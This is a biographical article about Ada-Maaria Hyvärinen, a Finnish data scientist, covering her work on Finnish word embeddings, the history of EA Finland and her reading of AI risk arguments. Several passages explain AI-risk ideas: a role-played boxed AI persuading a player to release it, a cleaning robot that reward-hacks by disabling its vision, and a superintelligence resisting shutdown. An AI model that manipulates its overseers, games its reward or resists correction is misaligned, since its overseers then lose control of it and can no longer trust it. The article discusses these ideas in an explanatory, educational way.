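# Ada-Maaria Hyvärinen: data scientist and effective altruism organiser in Finland

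## Studies, work in machine learning and first ideas about AI

Ada-Maaria Hyvärinen is a Finnish data scientist who helped build the effective altruism movement in Finland. Her best-known writing is a long post, *How I failed to form views on AI safety*, which she published in April 2022 on the EA Forum, the movement's main public discussion site. It describes how Hyvärinen, who builds machine learning systems for a living, spent several years trying to work out whether advanced AI could destroy humanity and did not reach a settled answer. On her forum profile, she describes herself as a volunteer at EA Finland, a professional data scientist and "confused about AI safety". Nearly everything on record about her comes from her own posts and comments, and she warns that other people may remember some events differently.

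Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. Some give to charities with well-measured results. Others work on existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed millions would count as existential only if humanity could never recover. Many people in EA put such risks first because a loss of that kind would also prevent everyone who might have lived later from existing.

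AI safety is the field that tries to keep AI systems, especially advanced ones, from causing serious harm. Much of the work concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, and superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability in nearly every field. The fear is that people will build such a system before they know how to give it acceptable goals, and will then be unable to stop it. In EA circles, "AI risk" usually refers to this danger. Hyvärinen learned to build much simpler programs, each of which did one job. They were based on machine learning (ML), in which the programmer fits a program's behaviour to data instead of writing the rules by hand.

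### Education

Hyvärinen took a bachelor's degree in mathematics, became interested in programming in her second year and went on to a master's programme in computer science. She chose the track in algorithms and machine learning because she found algorithms logical and fun. Machine learning seemed messy to her, and at first she disliked the probabilities in it. She came to like it for its applications, especially in natural language processing (NLP), the part of computing that deals with human language. NLP later became her speciality. She wrote her thesis for a research group and finished it in 2018.

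Hyvärinen does not name her university in the post, but it was very probably the University of Helsinki. She writes that a friend revived "the university's effective altruism club" in 2018, and the student association EA Helsinki was revived that year. Her track also fits, since the University of Helsinki's *Annual Report 2015* (2015) lists "Algorithms, Data Analytics and Machine Learning" among the computer science department's areas of teaching. By 2018 the department had reorganised its degrees, and none of the master's specialisms listed in the university's Finnish-language annual report, *Vuosikertomus 2018* (2018), still had machine learning in its name. But students who had started before the autumn of 2017 could still graduate under the old system, and Hyvärinen was already studying computer science in 2016. The department had 32 research groups in 2018, and she does not say which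 one she wrote her thesis for.

### Teaching a program Finnish

Hyvärinen gives a word embedding model that she trained in 2017 as an example of what drew her to the field. Computers can calculate only with numbers, so an embedding model represents each word, such as *koira* (dog), as a list of numbers called a vector. Words with similar meanings get similar vectors. The English linguist J. R. Firth is usually credited with inspiring this approach through his maxim "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." Applied Language Technology's *Introducing word embeddings*, part of an online course, opens its explanation with this quotation.

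Suppose that someone goes through a pile of Finnish text and counts how often three words stand close to *syö* (eats), *nukkuu* (sleeps) and *bensa* (petrol). With invented counts, the result might look like this:

| Word | Near *syö* | Near *nukkuu* | Near *bensa* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *koira* (dog) | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| *kissa* (cat) | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| *auto* (car) | 0 | 1 | 9 |

Each row is already a vector. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. To calculate it, you multiply the rows entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the product of the vectors' lengths. For dog and cat this gives (8×7 + 6×7 + 0×0) / (10 × 9.9), or about 0.99, close to the maximum of 1, even though nobody entered the fact that both are animals. For dog and car it gives 6 / (10 × 9.06), or about 0.07.

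Word2vec, a widely used program for making embeddings, learns by prediction rather than from a table of counts. It starts with random numbers for every word, goes through the text predicting which words appear near each other, and adjusts the numbers slightly whenever a prediction is wrong. After enough text, even the differences between vectors can carry meaning. The Turku NLP Group, a team of Finnish language technology researchers, runs a public demonstration where visitors can ask which word is to *vesi* (water) as *lintu* (bird) is to *ilma* (air). The program takes the vector for bird, subtracts air and adds water, and the nearest word should be *kala* (fish). Although the group used more than six billion words of Finnish from the internet, it cautions that most such analogies do not work particularly well, at least in Finnish.

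Finnish grammar makes the task harder. Finnish often adds an ending to a noun where English puts a separate word in front of it, as in *koiran* ("of the dog"), *koiralta* ("from the dog") and *koirille* ("to the dogs"). With about fifteen cases in singular and plural, and further endings for "my" or "also", one noun has hundreds of possible forms. A simple embedding model treats each form as a separate word, so it can't combine what the text shows about dogs across the different forms. Rare forms get poor vectors, and forms missing from the text get none. According to *Modeling Finnish language with character-word compositional Language Model*, a master's thesis from Aalto University, word-level models also become slow to train because vocabularies easily grow large in heavily inflected languages.

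One solution is to turn every word into its dictionary form first. CSC's *Word embeddings trained with word2vec from the Suomi24 corpus*, a set of vectors made from Finnish forum discussions, has one 128-number vector for each dictionary form, so *koiralta* ("from the dog") shares a vector with *koira* ("dog"). The drawback is that "from the dog" and "to the dog" also get the same vector. In *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information*, Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues kept the endings and built each word's vector by adding up vectors for the short strings of letters inside it. *Koira* and *koiralta* both contain *koi*, *oir* and *ira*, so evidence about one form improves the vector of the other. A form that never occurred in the text can also get a vector.

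Hyvärinen does not make clear which method she used. She calls the model simple and was surprised that it worked in Finnish as well as English: "it was like it understood my mother tongue." Her thesis may have grown out of the same interest. A repository called *fin eval* holds Finnish test material for a 2018 master's thesis on substrings in Finnish word vectors, including word pairs that people had scored for similarity from 0 to 10 and analogies such as man–woman, king–queen. This thesis may be hers, since the year and field match what she writes about herself. But this is a guess, because the repository does not give its author's full name and her post does not give her thesis's title.

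### Work as an AI developer

In 2018 Hyvärinen started as an AI developer at a large consulting company, which she does not name. In April 2022 she said she had five years of experience in AI, data science and machine learning, which presumably includes some work from before she graduated.

She explained in a comment under the post that part of her work as a data scientist was to estimate whether current technology could solve a given problem under given constraints. It was better to err on the side of caution, since promising a system nobody could build did more damage than turning down a project with little chance of success. She later saw the same caution in her thinking about AGI.

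Earlier, she also had to explain to people why AI was not a silver bullet. She regularly pointed out that ML needs data and interfaces. For example, a program that sorts a firm's customer complaints has to learn from old complaints that somebody has already sorted. If the firm threw those away, or its staff never agreed on the categories, the program has nothing to learn from. Even a model that sorts well in tests is of no use until somebody connects it to the systems that supply the messages and receive its answers. In a related complaint about research news, Hyvärinen said that a new finding does not automatically mean that anyone can put it into a product at the quality customers expect.

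### "Just" statistics and programming

Programming felt like magic to Hyvärinen from the start. After a couple of weeks of learning, she could encode grammar rules and have the computer print text with the correct word forms. AI felt magical in the same way, although she knew it was programming and statistics. She half-jokingly said that the most "sentient" program she ever made was a chatbot that imitated someone she knew. It ignored what she typed and picked phrases at random from a fixed list, but she still felt almost as if she were talking to the real person.

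In the public debate about AI, politicians worried about whether "the AI" would speak both of Finland's national languages, Finnish and Swedish, and salesmen said that everything would soon be automated. She thought they did not understand that there was no such thing as "the AI", only a variety of statistical models. She could forgive them, since even she and her fellow students sometimes found it hard to tell what was possible. Fear of evil machines seemed to her to be the same misunderstanding, influenced by films. She thought the real dangers were models that pick up human bias from their data, the use of AI by armies or totalitarian police, and the loss of jobs to automation. Her professors, whom she describes as competent and nice, also emphasised these dangers.

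She was right about how the programs worked, but the word "just" was the weak point in her reasoning. Someone who knows that a program consists of statistics knows how people made it, but not much about what later programs of the same kind will be able to do. Her Finnish embedding model was also just statistics, and it had done more than she expected. She writes about her younger self with a good deal of irony in these passages, so the post may make her sound surer than she was at the time.

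### First encounters with AI risk

The earliest encounter with ideas about AI that Hyvärinen describes was a role-playing game at a convention in 2016, when she was 25. The players took the roles of elite hackers who had just contacted a superintelligent AI through a text chat and were arguing over whether to release it. Hyvärinen's character was 19 and terminally ill, but had not told the others about the illness. During the argument, she asked the AI whether it could cure her. It replied that no cure was known, but that it would look for one if she released it, and that even if it failed, it would live forever and always remember talking to her. She typed the command to release it, which ended the game.

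Afterwards the organisers explained that they had based the game on the AI box, a real thought experiment by an AI researcher. Elsewhere in the post, Hyvärinen attributes it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most prominent writers on AI risk. It is a response to the view that a dangerous AI would be harmless if its makers cut it off from the outside world. The argument is that somebody has to be able to talk to the system for it to be much use, and an AI smarter than its keepers could persuade one of them to let it out. The game illustrates this rather well, since the AI found the one player with a private reason to let it out and did not even promise a cure.

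Hyvärinen thanked the woman who had played the AI for a touching game, but thought the experiment behind it was "kind of useless" because she saw no reason to assume that a superintelligent AI could be kept in a box. She already agreed with Yudkowsky's conclusion, and it did not worry her because she took it for granted that nobody would ever have to deal with such a system.

The other encounters from her student years amused her or made her want to tell people that they had no need to worry. Somebody in a newspaper warned against giving AIs too much access to the real world, for example through robot arms, in case they attacked people. A doctoral student in ML told her about Roko's basilisk, the idea of an immensely powerful future AI that will punish everyone who did not help to create it. Spreading the idea is supposed to make the AI more likely, because frightened people might start building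 it, and the student added that a real AI researcher had become angry when someone posted it online. A common objection is that once the AI exists, punishing people can no longer help to create it. Hyvärinen thought the basilisk was a weird story that some people apparently believed.

The estimate that annoyed her most came from a well-known astronomer, whom she does not name, in a newspaper discussion of the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans see no sign of other civilisations in so large a universe. He listed risks to humanity with a probability for each, giving synthetic biology 0.01% and AI "0–10%". She objected that there is quite a difference between 0% and 10%. The range runs from no danger at all to a thousand times the danger of synthetic biology. It may have been an honest statement of ignorance, but it gave a sceptical student no reason to look further. She knew nobody who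 took AI risk seriously until she began going to the revived student club in 2018.

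## From club member to organiser of EA Finland

The club Hyvärinen joined in 2018 had already become mostly inactive once. In 2013 a small group of Finns, some of whom had discovered EA through the website LessWrong, founded EA Finland as a national association and EA Helsinki as a student association. Three to ten people met about once a month, until jobs and doctoral theses left them little time for more than occasional informal meetings. At one meeting in 2018 a visitor, Charlie Rogers Smith, encouraged Onni Aarne, a first-year computer science student, to revive EA Helsinki. Aarne had never run a group, but nobody else there would commit time to it.

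Hyvärinen tells this story in *EA Finland* (2023), a long history of the Finnish groups. Eleven other people, including Aarne, gave her feedback on it, but she admits it emphasises her own experience.

### The monthly meetups

Aarne first advertised the club in a group chat where he, Hyvärinen and other friends held long debates. She went partly because she thinks people should support a friend who starts a club, and partly because the idea of helping others effectively interested her, even though it seemed weird. Several later organisers came from the same chat. This meant the club had people who liked talking to each other, but it also made the membership uniform, with a large share of computer scientists.

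The club met on the first Thursday of every month. Aarne picked a topic, such as whether to donate now or later, or longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. He thought up questions on the tram to the venue, and about ten people came to discuss them. Nobody had to read anything beforehand, and people who had read more explained things to the rest. Hyvärinen learned a lot about EA this way, but some visitors could not follow. A university lecturer who researched algorithms found the level intimidating and never came to another meetup, though he later read some EA books on his own.

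The career workshops impressed her more. In a couple of hours they introduced ideas from 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good through their careers. Aarne remembers the workshops as not especially well organised, but Hyvärinen had never had such good advice on planning a career.

For two years Aarne did nearly everything himself. He felt that he could not ask volunteers to do things, and when he did hand over a task, people did not always do it. Hyvärinen suspects that he also expected organisers to know more about EA than most members did. When a reader asked about his later role, she replied that she thought he was relieved to have others doing the organising. She added that a person can succeed at building a community without being ideally suited to it, and that if only one person can put in the effort at a given time, that person is the best one for the job.

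### How the pandemic made organisers

When Covid-19 reached Finland in spring 2020, the career club had met only twice in person. It moved to video calls on Discord and became a support group that met every two weeks. Each member took five to ten minutes to say how things were going, and the group then spent one to three hours helping members with things like changing jobs, negotiating a salary or getting on with a thesis. According to Hyvärinen, members most often acted on the advice to stop hesitating and contact the health services at their workplace or university.

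In September 2020 the group added weekly online work sessions, an idea it took from EA Estonia. Anyone could join, and many people did their homework there. Hyvärinen often just listened while walking or cooking. Most of the planning for EA Helsinki also happened in these sessions, so people who came regularly heard what needed doing and began to feel like organisers. But nobody wrote the decisions down, so members who missed a session had little chance of knowing what was going on.

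Hyvärinen thinks the pandemic helped the group grow. Before it, she had spent much of her free time organising role-playing events. When these stopped, she had time to read seriously about EA and to organise things. Karla Still, a student who had joined in 2019 and would later lead EA Finland, also became more involved when everything went online. By the end of the first pandemic year, about eight people were regularly helping Aarne. Miscommunication was common, and they never finished some of their projects.

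### The introductory programme and the strategy day

The group's first larger project that worked was an eight-week introductory programme, which it ran online in early 2021 for students and recent graduates. The organisers accepted 40 of the 49 applicants, and 34 completed the programme. The organisers had put a lot of effort into the marketing, especially the visuals, because they wanted the group to look less like a philosophy discussion club. The programme brought in new volunteers and made the existing ones more confident that they knew enough to teach others.

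It also worried Hyvärinen, because many more people now had opinions about how to run the group, and without any structure, nobody clearly had the authority to decide that it needed one. She tried to persuade Aarne to hold a strategy day. He said he did not know how, and asked her to organise one if she wanted it.

She held it in a park that summer because of the pandemic. Only about 60% of those who had shown interest came. They divided the work into areas such as the introductory programme, content, technology and community support, and afterwards 12 people took named responsibilities, four of whom had come straight from the introductory programme. The group also decided to call itself EA Finland, since few of its participants still studied at the University of Helsinki, but it officially remained EA Helsinki to avoid bureaucracy.

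The hardest post to fill was general coordinator. It went to Still, who was about to leave for an exchange in Germany, with help from Aarne, who was busy with his master's thesis. The others mostly worked on their own. Another organiser, Santeri Tani, remembers this as a deliberate choice to avoid hierarchy. Hyvärinen says nobody had time to take responsibility for the whole, which seems likelier, since both Still and Aarne had other commitments. At one point Still stepped back for a month or two and found that things had not become much more chaotic.

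### The donation website

In autumn 2021 Hyvärinen led a team of eight who built a Finnish-language website on effective giving. They spent about 400 hours on it, an average of 50 each. The site explains which charities the group recommends and sends visitors to the charities' own donation pages. The team chose to write everything itself and make its own decision about each recommendation, although it could have reused text and graphics from similar sites abroad. Hyvärinen was not sure the result was impressive for the time it took.

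She valued the project more for its effect on the group. After years of talking about doing good, the members had finished something, and she found it weird to tell her team that they were making the site because it might save someone's life. They also needed a legal entity to handle donations, so they revived the EA Finland association, which had held no meetings since its registration in 2013. But collecting donations directly proved harder than they had expected.

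She later wished that EA Finland had spent much less time on donation projects, including this one, because the group had underestimated the obstacles in Finland. In a parallel project, EA Helsinki members spent between 250 and 750 hours on a printed giving guide and gave it to 121 student organisations. Seventeen of these answered a survey six months later, and none of them had donated to a charity the guide recommended.

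### A paid job, one day a week

By January 2022 many volunteers felt overwhelmed. That winter eight of about 20 active organisers, including Hyvärinen, also took a course on AI safety. Each spent five to seven hours a week on it, which left them less time for the group's other work. The group decided to apply for money to pay staff. Six friends were candidates for the jobs and had to decide by consensus who would get them, a method that Still does not recommend.

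The EA Infrastructure Fund, which funds groups that build up the movement, approved the request in April. The grant paid for the working hours of two full-time employees, which Hyvärinen, Still, Tani and Vesa Hautala shared from May. Hyvärinen worked one day a week, about a tenth of the total, and took charge of career advising.

She describes the service in *How to set up a career advising system for your local EA group* (2024). Setting it up took the equivalent of two to three weeks of full-time work. Since the grant might not be renewed and she might not be able to stay, she designed it so that volunteers could run it without her. One volunteer reads the applications and passes each to a suitable adviser, who arranges and holds the call, logs it and tells the other advisers in a group chat how it went. By early 2024 there were 13 advisers. Most had taken a one-day course in which they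 practised on someone with a real career question, usually an organiser's friend who knew a little about EA. The trainees took turns giving advice for five or ten minutes while the others watched, then stopped to discuss it. Sometimes the person receiving the advice had not understood a comment that all the trainees admired.

Some advisers wanted to persuade people to switch to causes that EA ranks highly, since a person who moves to a more effective cause can do far more good. Hyvärinen disagreed. If somebody wants to make Finnish children healthier, she thinks the adviser should help with that and say openly that EA has little to offer on the details. She thinks a service that people can trust to respect their values is worth more than the slim chance of changing those values in an hour. Much of the advice is simple. One person was unsure whether a doctoral student could live on the salary,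 so they and their adviser looked up typical salaries, added up the person's expenses and found that the money was enough.

Hyvärinen found it harder to advise people on AI safety. Typically, someone had just finished the introductory programme, had heard that AI safety was important and wanted to explore it. She had serious doubts of her own. Mentioning them might put the person off a subject that deserved a closer look, but keeping quiet might seem dishonest. She tried to state her uncertainty and encourage people to read and decide for themselves, but found that this sometimes confused them.

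She left the paid job after eight months, when she found full-time work elsewhere, and Hautala took over. That puts her departure around the end of 2022 or the start of 2023. Her history of the groups, published on 14 January 2023, still lists her as an employee, so she either left later that month or had written the passage earlier. She stayed on as a volunteer and published the guide in that role in February 2024.

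Funding cuts tested her design that same month. EA Finland (2025) reported in its review of 2024 that the cuts had reduced its staff from 2.4 full-time equivalents to 0.6. Compared with the year before, the number of advising sessions fell by 18%, the number of people who completed the introductory programme fell by 34%, and volunteer projects fell from nine to none. Advising fell the least, which is some evidence that Hyvärinen's arrangement worked. But the numbers are small, with 33 people advised in 2024, and one paid employee remained. Hyvärinen had also written before the cuts took effect that the service had more advisers than it needed and too few applicants, so a shortage of advisers was not what limited it.

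It is harder to tell how much good the sessions do. Some people told her that it was the best career advice they had ever had, and she takes this seriously because Finns rarely give such strong praise. She also got almost no criticism, but she does not take that as proof that everyone benefited. She guesses that most people gain from spending 45 minutes thinking about their careers with somebody else, almost regardless of how good the adviser is.

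### Writing about the movement

Hyvärinen had learned about EA from friends in Helsinki long before she knew much about the movement abroad. Until September 2021 she was too scared to contact the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports local groups, because she assumed its staff were too busy for "some random national group". A mentoring scheme she had applied to suggested that she talk to Catherine Low, who worked at the Centre. The call made the people behind the names on the EA Forum seem real to her.

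In March 2022 she published a list of things she wished she had been told earlier. Newcomers may not realise, she wrote, that EA is an organised movement with paid professionals as well as a way of thinking. She had been surprised to learn that Finland's foreign ministry had funded research on existential risk in 2017. Newcomers may also think the movement is much bigger than it is. Its Facebook group had fewer than 21,000 members, and only 2,166 people had answered its 2020 survey, less than half the attendance at her favourite role-playing convention. Some newcomers may expect EA to have an answer for every cause, but she wrote that often nobody in EA knows the answer to a question such as how best to clean up the Baltic Sea. She suggested admitting this and thinking the question through together.

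Other misunderstandings come from culture. In *Cultural EA considerations for Nordic folks*, Hyvärinen explains to Finns why the movement's customs can seem odd. Many Finns feel that the state should take care of people, and that nobody should have to ask individuals for donations. She mostly agrees, but thinks individuals still need to help because the world falls short of this. EA organisations may assume that an applicant will move to Britain or America, and even those that allow remote work cannot always employ somebody under Finnish law. Advertisements for "extraordinary" people put Finns off, partly because Finnish schools and universities do not rank students, so many assume that they are average. The Finnish name, *efektiivinen altruismi*, is so technical that nobody understands it at first, and "EA" usually means first aid in Finnish. Most of this is based on her own observations,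 and she corrected a point about American tax breaks after readers objected.

In a post that followed her history of EA Finland, Hyvärinen argued that if local conditions differ this much, a group that copies its programme from Oxford or San Francisco will miss things. She calls a group a "satellite" if it mainly teaches material from elsewhere and hopes its members will leave to join "real" EA organisations. She thinks this is sensible for a new group, because introductory courses and career workshops are safe, beginners can run them, and funders understand them. But the safe choice looks best each time a group plans its next few months, so the group may never try anything else. She suggests that members ask what EA would look like if somebody had invented it in their country, or what they would do if solving the world's most pressing problems were up to them alone.

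She argues more convincingly for the problem than for her remedy. She regrets one copied project, the donation work, but names no original project that turned out better. She also concedes that more small organisations would be harder to coordinate, and that funders outside EA have their own aims. Many Finnish funders, for instance, want youth organisations to promote social inclusion, while most of EA Finland's activities suit people who are already well included. Alongside a full-time job, she could manage only about five hours of demanding volunteer work a week, and existing duties took up much of that. Her own career service is partly copied and partly original. It borrows its methods from 80,000 Hours but offers advice in Finnish from people who know Finnish universities and employers.

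In early 2021, Jemina Mikkola, a sociology student from outside the Helsinki group, interviewed eight of its current and former participants, including Hyvärinen, for her master's thesis. She concluded that EA is a "lifestyle movement", one that seeks social change mainly through its members' everyday choices, as veganism does. Hyvärinen summarised the thesis in English for the forum and pointed out that Mikkola had met the group when it had almost no organisation and few joint projects. She thought it might have looked different with paid staff and a donation website. She partly withdrew this objection because most members would probably still see working together as their best choice as individuals. When a reader doubted that eight people in Helsinki could represent the whole movement, Hyvärinen agreed and found it odd that Mikkola had not discussed this. She also suspected that the interviewees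 had mentioned only "serious sounding stuff" such as donating and career planning.

As the group's support person, Hyvärinen paid particular attention to what the interviewees had told Mikkola about pressure. Some felt guilty whenever they rested, and others despaired because they could never get the jobs that 80,000 Hours recommended. She wrote about such feelings in *Counterproductive EA mental health advice*, where she argues that well-meant attempts to motivate people who feel worthless can backfire. Friends often explain to them that feeling worthless is a bad strategy for doing good, but she thinks this tends not to address the actual problem.

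## How she met and studied the arguments for AI risk

Nearly everyone in the revived student club had studied computer science, but the first two people who talked to Hyvärinen about AI risk there came from philosophy. She knew one of them from a literary magazine. When she told him she worked in AI, he turned serious and said that people in EA had "quite mixed feelings about AI". She took this to mean the robot-arm kind of worry and not, for example, biased algorithms. He did not seem worried himself, and thought her job was cool. They went for lunch, and she spent an hour explaining how machine learning works.

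In 2019 Hyvärinen told another philosophy student that she did not believe in AI risk and wondered why anybody did. The student, who later became a researcher at an EA organisation, asked whether she had read *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The student also recommended the papers of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Hyvärinen went home and looked him up.

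### A paper about a cleaning robot

Her search led her to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah, Christiano and colleagues. It deals with accidents, in which a designer has one task in mind but the system does something harmful and unexpected. It describes five research problems and illustrates each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

| Problem | What the robot might do |
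|---|---|
| Side effects | Knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way |
| Reward hacking | Disable its own vision, if it earns its reward for finding no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away somebody's phone, because it can only rarely ask people what they have lost |
| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket while trying out ways to mop |
| Distributional shift | Use methods from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

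Despite the title, Hyvärinen did not find the paper very concrete. It looked to her like a list of good habits: use good reward functions, make models interpretable, and train them on data that represent the actual use. These things were obviously important in everyday ML work, so she could not see why anyone would write a whole paper about them. She assumed industry would solve these problems anyway because it needed to. She also decided the paper was philosophy and not science, since it had no maths.

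Distributional shift is a problem she could easily have met at work. Suppose a program learned to sort complaints from a training set of 80% emails and 20% phone transcripts, and the firm now receives equal numbers of each. One remedy is to weight every training example by how common that kind of input is in use divided by how common it was in training, or *p\**(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*). Emails then count 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times and transcripts 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times. This works only if the same message belongs in the same category in training and in use. Amodei and colleagues warn that nobody can test that assumption, so the program may fail without anyone noticing.

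Other problems had no standard remedy. "Use a good reward function" is sound advice, but the hard part is designing one. To protect the vases, a designer could penalise the robot for every difference between the room now and the room at the start, but then the robot would also score better by stopping people from moving their own things. A better penalty would compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still. But standing still isn't always safe either, because a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box can do harm.

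Still, her impression was close to the paper's intent. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* deliberately sets superintelligence aside and covers practical problems in ordinary ML. It acknowledges that case-by-case fixes had dealt with many of these so far, but argues that such fixes are unlikely to be enough for more autonomous systems. A programmer can make a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, because that danger is easy to foresee, but it is probably impossible to list every way in which a system running a power grid could fail. Hyvärinen's trust in industry also assumed that firms would find the failures in time. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the five problems with cases from real use, so commercial pressure had not eliminated those three.

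### Too ignorant, then too ordinary

Hyvärinen also borrowed *Superintelligence* from the library but soon gave up on it, because it was summer, the book was boring, and she was reading it mainly to debate better with someone she hardly knew. At the next meetup she announced that she would worry about people doing evil things with AI, such as building military drones, and not about "this futuristic superintelligence stuff", and nobody objected. She later admitted that she had done nothing about misuse either, and that the danger of misuse did not rule out a danger from superintelligence.

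In *How I failed to form views on AI safety*, she describes three "avoidance strategies" that kept her from having to decide. The first was to say that she did not know enough to have an opinion, because the people who worried about AI had read a book that she had not. She knew that she could fix this by reading more, but had little reason to do so just for a discussion club. Some of the computer science students in the club were already convinced, but she doubts that she would have listened to them, since she had much more experience of ML. She also did not know how many leading figures in EA took the risk seriously. If she had known, she might have decided that EA was not for her and only kept donating to charities recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell.

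This became harder as she grew more involved and saw that people were actually trying to prevent the end of the world. She worked in AI, so AI risk was the obvious place for her to help. Claiming ignorance now felt untruthful, so she moved on to the idea that she was a bad fit for the work, whether or not it mattered. She found plenty of support for this on the 80,000 Hours website, where the career stories featured exceptional people and some of the advice was meant for only 10 to 20 people in the world. She guessed that 80,000 Hours was trying to change perhaps 500 careers, and thought hers could hardly be among the 500 most important on Earth.

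An episode of the organisation's podcast convinced her that working on AI safety required a doctorate in ML from a particular group at a particular top university, which made her a little sad but also relieved. Another student in the club heard the same passage and concluded that a motivated person did not even need a doctorate. Hyvärinen gives her own reaction as an example of people hearing what they want to hear.

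### Two meanings of "AI"

She occasionally tried to read what EA writers had published about AI safety, but could not reconcile it with her experience of AI at work. There, AI was neat but limited, and neither powerful nor dangerous, whereas in EA it was both. She hypothesised that the word had split into two meanings, as "bank" has, and called them "AI (work)" and "AI (EA)". AI (work) needed training data and algorithms, while AI (EA) seemed to need only computing power, and would become superhuman once there was enough to simulate a human brain.

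The hypothesis was convenient because it explained how she could work in AI and know nothing about AI (EA), and it meant her skills were irrelevant to keeping AI (EA) safe. She could not rule out that somebody would build AI (EA) in the next 200 years, so she would not complain about people who worked on it. But they seemed very sure what it would be like, and she could leave the work to them.

Then she saw *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley*, an advertisement from Redwood Research and Lightcone Infrastructure. It offered about 20 people three weeks of training, with all expenses paid, so that they could work on AI safety. They would learn PyTorch, a common toolkit for building ML models, in the first week. They would spend the second rebuilding two language models, GPT-2 and BERT, from scratch, and the third training models of the same type. To Hyvärinen this sounded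 very much like her daily work, and much of it fell within her speciality, NLP. She reasoned that if people had to learn this to make AI safe, her skills could not be irrelevant.

She concluded only that "at least the strict polysemy hypothesis" was wrong. The course showed that the organisers expected present methods to be useful for research on future systems, but not that those systems would have the powers EA writers attributed to them, which was what had first puzzled her. By then she had also noticed that people no cleverer or better at maths than she was had formed opinions on AI safety and built careers on them.

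### Other people's risks

She had meanwhile given up the argument from misuse, but she still found other ways to turn her attention away from AI. She caught herself thinking that AI risk was overhyped and that other existential risks were much more likely. Pandemics clearly happen, and she doubted that every laboratory put safety first, so she thought a deadly disease could well escape from one, though she added that she was not a biologist.

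She was alarmed that she seemed to find existential risks likely only when she knew nothing about the subject. She wondered whether some biologists privately doubted the danger from pandemics, as she doubted the danger from AI, and kept quiet for the same reasons. Perhaps everyone who believed in existential risks believed only in those they did not understand. She now thinks this is clearly wrong, although she still suspects that some beginners choose a risk for its "vibe" rather than after comparing them all. But this worry gave her a good reason to study AI risk, the one she was best equipped to check.

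Hyvärinen finally changed course because of the effect she had on others. By 2021 she was helping to run EA Finland, and several people there told her that they disliked the speculative talk about AI but did not know enough to judge it. One had come to take AI risk less seriously because Hyvärinen, who knew about AI, did not seem to think it was important. The same person added that a friend who also knew about AI thought it was extremely important. People who could not judge the question themselves were treating her hesitation as evidence, although she had never looked into the matter properly.

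A friend outside EA, an algorithms researcher, then read all the EA books she had recommended. He found *Superintelligence* "a bit nuts", but thought that Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who wrote *Human Compatible* (2019), was clearly not a madman. He could not explain why Russell worried about AI while the machine learning professor at their university did not, so he chose to stay out of the debate. Hyvärinen felt that she could no longer do the same, because she had a degree in the subject and several years of paid work. She decided to read until she was either convinced or knew exactly where she disagreed.

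### *Superintelligence*

The central argument of Bostrom's book rests on two claims he had already defended in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so greater intelligence does not make a system kind. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. For example, a machine that makes paperclips and a machine that proves theorems can both achieve more if they have more resources and nobody switches them off. A superintelligence with a badly chosen goal would therefore probably resist correction, and it might be capable enough to take over the world. Most of the obvious precautions against this have flaws.

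Hyvärinen finished the book in 2021 and told a small EA group chat that some of it was so weird that "now I actually take AI risk way less seriously". She credited it with explaining why the first solutions that come to mind are not so easy to carry out. But she felt that Bostrom seemed to believe technology had essentially no limits. He discussed using lie detection to stop people from secretly developing AI. He also wrote that if only people already alive count, it is better to hurry AI along despite the danger, because those people will die anyway unless AI makes them immortal. She also found undefined variables in the more technical parts.

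Hyvärinen was most bothered by the aliens in a proposal that Bostrom calls "Hail Mary". The designers would point their AI towards the values of superintelligences built by aliens, since these might be closer to human values than those of a random AI. She first objected that the book's estimate of 10^58 future lives assumed a universe without aliens. She then found that Bostrom meant aliens in other universes, which removed the contradiction but did not reassure her. As she understood it, the AI would approximate the alien superintelligences' values by simulating all of physics, which Bostrom described as less ideal but "more easily implementable". One reader of her post thought the proposal had more to do with reasoning about hypothetical cases than with running a simulation, but agreed that it was weird.

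None of this affects the two theses, since someone can reject the Hail Mary proposal and still expect a superintelligence to resist being switched off. But her reaction was fairly reasonable. Hardly anyone can check what a superintelligence would do, so readers have to judge how far to trust the author by looking at the claims they can check, and a programmer has a fair idea of what is easy to implement. She found one sentence on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that works on AI risk, more convincing than the whole book. It suggested that the future of civilisation may depend on "our ability to write code that works correctly on the first deploy".

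Hyvärinen had seen AI risk as an important problem with boring solutions. For a time, she came to see the problem as unreal but the solutions as entertaining. She liked the sound of coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. Combining many people's wishes into one decision is a problem in social choice theory, a branch of maths that she knew soon leads to uncomfortable conclusions. A friend told her that Yudkowsky no longer believed in the idea, so she dropped it.

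### *Human Compatible*

Russell says that engineers today build AI by giving a system a fixed objective and making it as good as possible at achieving it. This works while the system is weak, but nobody can write down everything that people care about, and a very capable system will pursue whatever its makers wrote, including the mistakes. Russell proposes machines that are uncertain about what people want and have to learn it from their behaviour.

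This uncertainty would make such a machine accept being switched off. Suppose it gives a plan a 60% chance of gaining its user 10 points and a 40% chance of losing them 10. If it goes ahead, the expected value is 0.6×10 − 0.4×10 = 2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it lets the user decide whether to switch it off, and the user stops only bad plans, the expected value is 0.6×10 + 0.4×0 = 6, so this is its best option. A machine certain of its plan would gain nothing by asking. The argument's weak points are its assumptions that the user judges correctly and that the machine can learn human preferences well enough. Hyvärinen noticed the second, writing in her summary for the group chat that understanding people is exactly what is hard for AIs.

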